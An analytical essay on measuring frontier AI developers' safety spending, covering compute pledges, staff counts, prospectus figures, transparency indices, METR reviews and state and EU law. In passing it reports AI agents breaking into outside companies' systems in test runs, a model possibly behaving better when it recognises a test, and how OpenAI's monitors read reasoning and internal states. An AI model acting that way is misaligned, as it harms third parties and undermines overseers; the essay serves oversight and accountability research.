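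OpenAI also gave a rough indication of how it divides its resources in February 2026, when Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". He was responding to ten current and former employees who had said that the company was moving resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026).

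Chen's claim is specific enough to be true or false, since "the majority" means more than half. But it doesn't show what share goes to safety, because long-term research includes work on making models more capable. Chen himself, for example, mentioned the company's plans for an automated researcher. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits". The company therefore probably has records of which projects received compute, and could use them to work out how much went to alignment research.

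### Counting safety staff from outside

AI developers declined to tell a Bloomberg Opinion columnist how many safety staff they had, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, according to the column in Mint. In March 2026, Glass.ai counted 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

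Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people whose work involved making AI safe. Its broad definition of this work included security and preventing harm to users' mental health. It also looked at people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and counted temporary safety fellows and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Some of these people may not be employees, so the 373 may include people outside the 11,000.

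However, a search like this will miss people who say little about their jobs online, and it leaves out those who spend only part of their time on safety. If Glass.ai found only half of the full-time safety staff, the true share would be 6.8%. For the share to be 20%, the four companies would need about 2,200 safety staff, and Glass.ai would have to have missed five out of every six. The estimate therefore casts doubt on any claim that a fifth of these companies' employees work full time on safety, but it is too imprecise to show whether the share is 3% or 7%.

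OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said that the estimates were too low, but none gave a figure of its own. xAI didn't respond. Anthropic objected that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI.

This objection is plausible, because an engineer who designs a training run to make a model both safer and more useful might not have "safety" in her job title. But a company that knows 119 is materially too low must have some idea of the right number. It could have published a range, or counted only the teams whose main job was safety and explained whom that left out. Readers have some reason to treat the missing number as bad news, though a cautious company might also stay silent because critics would hold it to any number it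 gave.

### A second 20% from OpenAI

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and expanded the monitoring of its most capable models. It said the monitoring takes compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Inference is the computation a model does to produce answers or actions.

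OpenAI's monitoring covers training and tests in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools, and all use of a model called Astra. One part of the system reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Classifiers also monitor the model's internal state and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert OpenAI's staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that time.

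This 20% is measured against the inference being monitored, so it isn't comparable to the 20% of compute that OpenAI pledged in 2023. If monitored inference makes up 10% of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring uses 2% of the total. If it makes up 40%, the monitoring uses 8%. Even a company that used all its other compute for monitored inference would use a sixth of the total on monitoring, because 20 units of monitoring for every 100 of inference is 20 out of 120. OpenAI didn't say how much of its compute the system covers, so outsiders can't calculate monitoring's share of the total.

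Under Altman's 2024 wording, OpenAI could count all of this monitoring toward its 20% for safety. Under the 2023 wording, it would have to argue that monitoring today's models counts as work on superintelligence alignment. That argument has some merit, since people might use similar methods to control much more capable models.

The figure is still useful to an engineer who wants to know what this kind of monitoring costs, but a drop in the percentage over time could mean either that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to monitor its models or that it was checking them less thoroughly. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the cost came from internal research and that the company wouldn't pass it on to customers.

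### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published the most carefully defined figure so far for the share of an AI company's resources that goes to safety. Reuters reported that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, and that the share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. *אנתרופיק מציגה*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, gives the week as July 13 to 20.

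Other news reports described these figures differently. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Scripps News also gave this range as a share of the company's computing resources. By these accounts, Anthropic would be using up to 12% of all its compute to monitor its models.

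The Reuters version is almost certainly right. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and Globes also report the 6% as a share of research and development, and the 12% as a share of the AI-driven part of it. In its post, Anthropic treats the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute as separate measurements, so the compute figure is unlikely to refer to monitoring alone.

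The two percentages are shares of different totals, so they aren't the ends of a range. Suppose Anthropic used 100 units of compute for research and development, including 25 for AI-driven research. Safety would get 12% of those 25 units, or 3 units. For its overall share to be 6%, safety would also need 3 of the remaining 75 units, or 4%.

If AI-driven research then grew to 50 of the 100 units and neither rate changed, safety would get 6 units from the AI-driven half and 2 from the other half. The overall share would rise from 6% to 8% without anyone deciding to prioritize safety more. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that Claude leads rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August, so such a change could happen quickly. To interpret next year's figure, readers would need to know how much of the research compute was AI-driven.

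The 6% may understate Anthropic's safety effort, since it excludes compute that served safety and capability equally and doesn't include researchers' own work. Between the sample week and the end of August, Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If that monitoring counts as safety research, the share may have risen since July.

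Gan cites a 2024 paper in which Bengio and colleagues call for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is well below that, but it is a share of compute. Budgets also include salaries, so safety's share of the company's budget may be higher.

Until Anthropic's planned outside evaluators start work, readers have to take its word for the figures. The company expects the figures to change if developers coordinate on slowing down, which seems reasonable. For example, if Anthropic halved its capability research and left safety unchanged, the safety share would rise from 6% (6 of 100 units) to about 11% (6 of 53).

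### What the prospectus adds

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its finances, and false statements to investors can bring legal penalties. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. According to its cover, the information in this preliminary version is incomplete and may change.

Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. According to The Indian Express, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. These totals include compute for every purpose, so outsiders can't tell from them how much the company spends on safety.

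According to Gan, the filing describes the compute as "a single, fungible pool", which Anthropic divides among research, model development, serving customers and internal use. Safety isn't listed separately and presumably falls under several of these uses, since research may include work on making models safer and serving customers may include filtering their requests. An investor would find it hard to work out safety's share of the compute from these categories.

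Compute that doesn't serve paying customers is easier to estimate. Gan puts it at 73% or more of compute spending, based on one frontier lab's 2026 accounts. The lab is presumably Anthropic, whose filing he quotes, though he doesn't name it in his introduction. If the percentage applies to the first half of the year, Anthropic spent at most $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers and at least $6.5 billion on other compute. The latter would include training, research and internal use, and perhaps free use of Claude. Most of it probably has little to do with safety.

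Combining this with the July figure gives a very rough estimate in dollars. Josh You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, which includes the sample week. If 73% of that went to AI research and development, and 6% of the research compute went to safety, then safety research used about

$10 billion × 0.73 × 0.06 = $440 million

of compute in the quarter, or 4.4% of the total. That is about as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023, which You puts at $433 million.

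This estimate is too high if part of the 73% went to free users or office work, and too low if mixed training should count as safety. It also leaves out salaries and the filters that run while Claude serves customers. An investor could use it to rule out extreme claims, such as the claim that Anthropic spends half its money on safety, but not to tell whether the company is more careful than its rivals.

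The prospectus also suggests that a developer could give up a lot of revenue by enforcing its policies more strictly, a cost of safety that no spending figure would include. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It keeps earning money from them while it investigates. Its revenue for those nine months was about $33 billion, so between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion came from such customers. Some of them may have broken commercial rules that have nothing to do with safety.

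Companies write prospectuses to persuade investors, who may see safety as a cost. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, a company may describe the same safety programme as a major sacrifice in a safety report and as a modest expense in a prospectus. An audited figure for safety spending would make it harder to give both descriptions.

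Mowshowitz expected the next amendment to the filing to add third-quarter results and a share price. Those results would update the company's totals, but investors would still need a breakdown of spending by purpose to learn how much went to safety.

### Staff moves and a delayed model

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published an essay announcing that the company had postponed training its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. The first group came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and the second included some senior technical leaders.

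Anthropic didn't publish a starting headcount, which it had also declined to give in March, so outsiders can't tell how large a change this is. If "dozens" means 50, about 150 people moved in all. That would have more than doubled Anthropic's safety staff if it started with the 119 people Glass.ai found. If it started with 450, which would fit its complaint that 119 was far too low, the staff grew by a third.

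Some of the new work also protects Anthropic's business. The company is building restricted computing clusters to prevent theft of its models and technology, and it plans to move more research into them to protect its algorithmic secrets. It also reports fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret because a trivial bug and a serious weakness may each count as one issue.

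Moving 150 people would barely affect a total spending figure. At $500,000 a year each, they would cost $75 million a year, about 0.2% of the nearly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter. Yet taking senior people away from training new models could slow the company down considerably.

The delay may be more expensive. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. If the new model raised revenue by only 5%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $390 million in sales. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help with research on future ones. A spending figure would leave out the cost of these delays too, since waiting doesn't require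 the company to buy anything.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the model to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that no incident had prompted the decision. But in October the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, had demanded information about the safety and security of Anthropic's products. The company was therefore under some outside pressure, which makes the delay weaker evidence of its priorities.

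Outsiders can see when Anthropic releases a model, but not when it planned to start training the model. They also can't easily tell how many delays there have been. The Indian Express reports that the October prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month in training an advanced model, to improve protection against theft. This may be the same delay that Amodei announced in November, so a reader who counts both could be counting one delay twice.

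### Which figures are comparable

None of these figures is enough to rank OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has published two promises and the cost of one monitoring system, while Anthropic has measured the safety share of its research compute for one week. Glass.ai applied the same method to four companies, but a company could appear to have a larger safety team because its staff write more detailed LinkedIn profiles.

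Comparisons over time are more promising. If Anthropic repeats its July measurement with the same rules, readers can see whether the share has changed, even if they disagree about what should count as safety.

| Figure | What it counts | Total it is divided by | Could outsiders check it? | What it is comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: 20% pledged | Compute for superintelligence alignment over four years | Compute secured by July 2023 | No, because the pledge gave no amounts | None of the other figures |
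| OpenAI, August 2024: at least 20% pledged | Compute for all safety work | "The computing resources", with no date | No | None of the other figures |
| Kokotajlo, August 2024: about 16 people | OpenAI staff working on AGI safety | None | Partly, by asking former colleagues | His earlier figure of about 30 |
| Glass.ai, March 2026: 373 people | Full-time safety staff at four developers | More than 11,000 employees | Roughly, by repeating the search | A later search by the same method |
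| OpenAI, August 2026: about 20% | Compute for monitoring | Inference compute that it monitors | No | Later costs of the same system |
| Anthropic, September 2026: about 6% | Safety compute, July 13–20 | Compute for AI research and development | Not yet, but it plans to admit evaluators | Later Anthropic figures under the same rules |
| Anthropic, September 2026: about 12% | Safety compute, July 13–20 | Compute for AI-driven research and development | Not yet, but it plans to admit evaluators | Later Anthropic figures under the same rules |
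| Anthropic, October 2026: $8.95 billion | All compute and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | None | Partly, through its financial accounts | Its compute totals for other periods, but no safety figure |
| Anthropic, November 2026: dozens of staff, then over 100 more | Staff moved to safety and security | None | No | None, without a starting headcount |

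## What studies of published safety reports have found

Outsiders can see very little of what developers spend on safety, so for now they have to judge a safety report mainly by its contents. A report is complete if it covers what a reader needs to know, and accurate if its claims are true. Reports have predictive value if developers with better ones later have fewer or less serious accidents. Most research has looked at completeness. A few outside reviewers have checked the accuracy of particular reports, and hardly anyone has studied predictive value.

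### Expert grades

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, mostly from public documents, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, with each expert grading the domains they knew best. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them. The table shows the overall scores and three of the six domains.

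| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C− | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

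The current harms domain comes closest to measuring safety itself, because it includes models' scores on four sets of safety benchmarks, along with each company's incident record and military work. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both did better than Meta in this domain. Meta still finished well ahead of them overall, partly because it has published a safety framework and they haven't. A company with excellent precautions that it didn't disclose would get poor grades in several domains.

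The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't verify individual claims, so it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. None of its 37 indicators measures what a company spends on its own safety work. For example, companies rarely disclose how much they invest in protecting their models from theft, so the institute couldn't assess it.

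Changes in the scores are also hard to interpret. Meta answered the latest survey but not the previous one, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. xAI answered the previous survey but not the latest, and its score fell from 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition to 0.65. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, and the answers also give reviewers more to grade. Both companies may also have changed their practices, but readers can't tell from the scores how much of each change came from whether the company answered the survey.

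### Counting disclosures

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The indicators cover the data, computing power and labour that go into a model, the model itself, and how people use it. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

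The average final score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. Anthropic, which the Future of Life Institute ranks first, was in a middle group that averaged 36. A company can earn points by publishing test results whether the results are good or bad, so IBM's higher score doesn't mean that its models are safer than Anthropic's. A company can sometimes also earn a point by disclosing that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it.

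The drop from 58 probably overstates how much more secretive companies have become, because Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the old indicators unchanged and made some of the others stricter. But they did find some real reversals. For instance, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

One indicator is close to a safety compute figure because it covers how a developer divides compute among the teams that build and release its model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points in that indicator's group. Disclosing the full split would earn a developer one point, the same as naming the company that supplies its compute.

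Wan and colleagues also found that public information is easy to overlook. Six companies hadn't submitted their own reports, so the researchers searched for the information themselves and had an AI agent do the same search. For each company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, and the researchers found information the agent had missed on 8. An investor who spent only an afternoon searching would presumably miss much more.

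### Tests before and after safeguards

A published test result can mislead readers who don't know which version of the model the developer tested. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, distinguish tests of a model without safeguards from tests of the version that customers use. Tests without safeguards estimate how much harm the model could do if someone stole it or got around its protections. Tests with safeguards measure how well those protections work. Bowen and Dombrowski work at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation.

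They illustrated the difference with four models from 2024. They estimated each model's dangerous knowledge with questions about chemistry, then counted how often it complied with 39 openly dangerous requests:

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

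GPT-4o complied with several times as many dangerous requests as o1, although the chemistry scores alone would make the two models look equally dangerous. In the second column, o1 looks like Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a thief would learn much more from o1. If a regulator considered 60% too high a score on the chemistry questions, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before release, while OpenAI's priority for o1 would be to protect it from theft and tampering.

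The experiment used only 39 requests, so a rate of 10–15% is four to six answers. Differences among the three lower rates therefore mean little, but GPT-4o's rate is clearly higher. Bowen and colleagues also had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used multiple-choice questions that the protected versions almost never refused. The models' true level of dangerous knowledge could be higher than measured.

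A review of companies' safety reports in early 2025 found that few included results from tests both with safeguards and with safeguards reduced or removed. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic tested a version of Claude that refused less often, but didn't report how well Claude's safeguards worked. Google reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, even though customers could easily remove the safeguards by retraining versions of the model on any data they liked.

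Bowen and colleagues argue that whether a model refuses dangerous requests matters even if it knows nothing dangerous, because its refusals show whether the same safeguards would work on a more capable successor. The objection that one good result is enough seems right for a customer choosing a model today, but a regulator also has to consider future models.

Reporting test results both with and without safeguards would also help readers interpret a safety budget. Suppose two developers each spend $50 million on safeguards, and each developer's model would comply with 90% of dangerous requests without them. With safeguards, the first model complies with 10% and the second with 50%. Readers need both sets of results to see that the first developer got twice the reduction for the same money.

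### METR's check of Anthropic's reasoning

Neither index examines whether the evidence in a report supports its conclusion, but METR examined this for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether, with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

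According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer employees could give was "unlikely", which meant a probability below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%, so the answers couldn't support a claim that the risk was very low.

Anthropic followed up with five employees who had initially given a higher answer, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR considered this a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

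METR also doubted that employees could judge the model's abilities accurately, since its own earlier research had found that people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. And it thought Anthropic had chosen the wrong threshold, because progress could speed up dangerously without full automation, for example if AI carried out all the experiments while people only chose the direction of research.

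METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It based its judgment on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR suggested that Anthropic could also report leading indicators such as its spending on various inputs to AI research, which is a different figure from safety spending. METR wanted this information to support the report, not replace it.

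In March, METR (2026) had come to a similar view of Anthropic's separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic hadn't found in its assessment. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

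Reviewers can't rely on a public record in this way when a developer uses a powerful model only internally, so the developer's own report matters more. Reviews can also lag behind the technology. METR's review of the February report, published in May, doesn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had described in April.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The incidents companies disclosed that summer are a rough test of how well earlier reports had prepared readers. They include the three hacks of outside companies that Anthropic found in 141,006 test runs, and six earlier incidents of its own that OpenAI disclosed in September.

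Anthropic's reports had rated the risk of a catastrophe. That risk can be very low even if a model occasionally breaks into another company's systems, so the incidents don't prove that the ratings were wrong. But the ratings didn't show how often an agent would exceed its permissions, which a bank would want to know before letting one into its systems. METR's March review came closer to a useful warning, because METR suspected that Opus 4.6 misbehaved in other ways that nobody had detected yet. That warning was too general to give readers much reason to think a model might break into a real company.

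Outsiders learned the number of incidents only because the companies chose to disclose it. They also learned only through voluntary disclosure that Anthropic had run contractors' chats without bioweapon filters for eleven months. No test of a model would have revealed that procedural decision.

Rare behaviour can also escape an honest and careful assessment. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 1 in 47,000. If a developer tried a model 1,000 times before release and the rate was the same, the probability of seeing at least one such incident would be

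1 − (1 − 1/47,000)^1,000 = 2%

Raising that probability to 95% would take about 141,000 runs. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and similar, which is unrealistic because some kinds of test give an agent many more chances to do harm. Still, it shows why readers can learn little from a finding of "no worrying behaviour" unless they know how many runs the developer did and in what settings.

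The publication schedule adds a delay. Anthropic's August risk report covers events only up to July 15, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). The company plans to publish a report every three to six months, so an incident on July 16 might not appear in one until four to seven months later, unless the company announced it separately.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures do not show that they are less safe than developers that disclosed nothing. If another developer's agents broke into companies at the same rate but it reviewed only 10,000 runs, it would expect to find 0.2 incidents and would most likely report none. Published figures for spending on monitoring would help readers interpret a report of no incidents.

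### Risk reports or safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a particular setting. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research recommends that developers instead publish risk reports, which give the important evidence both for and against safety. These would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and gaps in the evidence, in enough detail for readers to estimate the risk themselves. Developers wouldn't necessarily have to rate the risk.

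Redwood's main reason is that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to think so, and their company will want the argument to make it look good. Redwood also expects that companies would go ahead even without a good case, and would publish a bad one. Since experts disagree widely about the dangers of powerful AI, the underlying evidence would be useful to more readers than one company's argument.

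The main objection is that developers should have to prove their models safe, because they can hide damaging evidence or avoid looking for it. If they only had to report what they had found, the public might hear that there was no compelling evidence of danger and take this as permission for developers to continue. Under a safety case, the same lack of evidence would count against the developer.

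Redwood Research agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but doubts that a failure to prove safety would be shocking enough to make anyone act. It would let developers include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise, and wants them to admit when they can no longer make a convincing one.

I find the objection strongest where readers can't tell whether a developer looked for problems. It would be somewhat weaker if developers also had to publish what they spent on testing and monitoring.

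Anthropic calls its current document a risk report, but the numbered argument in the misalignment section looks much like a safety case.

### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who sees only a finished report can find bad reasoning but will have trouble finding missing facts. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer but remains independent of it, could have spoken to the five employees who changed or clarified their answers in the survey of 16, for example. She could also search the logs for incidents that the company had left out. She would need to choose where to look and ask engineers which tests had gone wrong, because at the rate in Anthropic's tests, a random sample of 1,000 runs would miss the break-ins 98% of the time.

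In Redwood's ideal arrangement, the evaluators would write the risk report themselves. They would have the same access as employees but be outside the company's management, have no financial conflict of interest, and be publicly known. The company could respond to their concerns before publication and redact trade secrets or dangerous details under a published policy. Outside reviewers would then say whether the redactions removed important evidence.

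Parts of this arrangement already exist. A progress report by METR (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Readers can't see redacted material, so such a statement gives them some basis for trusting the rest of the report. Anthropic's plan to host outside evaluators would put more of the arrangement in place.

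Readers should trust such evaluators less if the company can silence them. Suppose 20 of 100 reviews find a serious problem and the company blocks half of those. Readers see 90 reviews, of which only 11% are critical, and will think too well of the company unless they know that ten are missing. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February report, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed a veto. In future, METR wants companies to be able to redact reviews but not block them.

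Someone also has to request an external review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can do so for a risk report, but according to thezvi, it hadn't done so for the August report.

Embedding evaluators in a company could also make its staff less open with each other. Redwood Research warns that managers might share less evidence of danger internally if an outsider could publish it. Employees might stop writing down their doubts, so both the evaluator and the company would learn less. A rule that protected drafts and informal messages but not incident records might reduce this problem.

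### Whether better reports predict safer conduct

To test whether safety reports predict incidents, researchers would have to score companies' reports first and count their incidents afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's scores could be used for the first step. But with nine companies, the correlation between scores and incidents would have to be stronger than about 0.67, positive or negative, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The companies would also need to search for incidents about equally hard, because those that searched harder would tend to find more and so look more dangerous.

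There is already some evidence about one kind of content, promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Readers who had relied on those pledges to predict the companies' actions in 2026 would have been too optimistic.

Researchers could learn more by testing individual forecasts instead of whole companies. In each report, a developer might predict how often its agents will exceed their permissions over the next quarter and state how confident it is. If it claimed 90% confidence in each of 20 forecasts, about 18 should come true. If the forecasts were independent, a well-calibrated developer would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting only 12 or fewer right. An embedded evaluator could check the outcomes.

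Developers would have to make forecasts specific enough to be proven wrong, unlike a rating such as "very low." To learn whether reports predict anything that budgets don't, researchers would also need comparable spending figures from the same companies and years.

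## What the law requires and what has been proposed

Researchers could get comparable figures on safety spending if a law required every frontier developer to report them on the same terms. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has a detailed code of practice, but none of them requires developers to publish how much money, staff time or compute they put into safety. US securities rules require listed companies to report many details of their costs, but not these figures.

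### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, but the public can't see these summaries.

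One of the ten topics is how the developer makes sure it carries out its framework. The developer could mention its budget or staffing there, but it doesn't have to.

SB 53 might still apply to a developer that lies about its safety spending. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer claimed to have spent $50 million testing a model for bioweapon risks but had actually spent $12 million, it would seem to have made a false statement about managing catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could presumably sue. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to report their safety spending to the state, so the state would probably learn of the lie only through an investigation or from an employee.

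A developer could also make a spending promise legally binding by putting it in its framework, because SB 53 penalises large developers that don't comply with their own frameworks. If OpenAI made its 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute in such a document today, the state could ask whether the company was keeping it. The risk of a penalty gives developers a reason to leave numbers out. They can also change a promise later, as long as they publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

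New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate covers the same ten topics as SB 53 but requires developers to describe them "in detail". It has a similar ban on false statements and also doesn't mention safety spending.

However, RAISE might let a regulator ask for spending figures without a new law. Large developers can't operate a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act requires the statement to include basic facts such as names, addresses and major owners, along with "all the information required by the office". According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the office can write rules to implement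 the act, so it could try to add safety spending to the form. A developer might argue that the legislature meant the office to collect only facts like those listed, and a court might agree. Developers would also normally renew the statement only every two years, which is too infrequent for most readers.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It closely follows the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no duty to report safety spending. Large developers will send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state's emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

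Illinois also requires an annual compliance audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no such requirement. If a developer's framework promised a certain number of safety staff, the auditor might have to check whether the developer employed that many. An amendment requiring developers to disclose their safety spending could also require the auditors to check the figure.

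Such an amendment might be hard to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that earlier versions of both RAISE and SB 53 required outside evaluation, but the requirement was dropped before the bills became law. It also finds that the bills that passed were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice. Developers were already publishing safety frameworks when legislators made them compulsory, but they seldom publish their safety spending.

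Federal policy has mostly relied on voluntary measures, such as the testing in the June 2026 executive order. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would instead require developers to submit to tests by the Department of Energy. The department could request materials including code, training data and model weights, but the bill doesn't specifically list safety budgets.

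### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI contains more about resources. It sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed its chapter on safety and security. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the code for the staff of AI companies. Signatories commit to giving their risk management teams appropriate resources, which under Measure 8.2 include people, money and compute. Their evaluators should have adequate compute, staff and engineering support, and enough time with a model before its release, with at least 20 business days recommended.

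These duties require developers to spend enough, but not to publish the amount. The code doesn't define "appropriate" with a number, so a developer with 10 evaluators and one with 200 could both say they comply.

The European AI Office, which enforces the rules, can find out more than the public can. It can request information it needs to assess compliance with the AI Act, which could include the budget of a risk management team. A developer that gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. Developers must also record how much compute they used to train each model and provide the figure on request, so the office could compare a developer's testing compute with its training compute.

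### US securities rules

Publicly traded companies must file annual and quarterly reports, and executives who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison. Two recent standards from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, require companies to break down their expenses in more detail.

The first, from 2023, concerns segments, which are parts of a business that its managers review separately. A company must disclose a segment's significant expenses if its chief operating decision maker, usually the chief executive, regularly receives those figures and they count toward the segment's reported profit. The rule also covers companies with only one segment. Safety spending would appear only if it was significant and the chief executive regularly received a separate figure for it. Anthropic says it assesses its compute as a total, so the rule is unlikely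 to reveal how much of that compute goes to safety. The rule also slightly discourages a chief executive from asking for a regular safety figure, because the company might then have to publish it.

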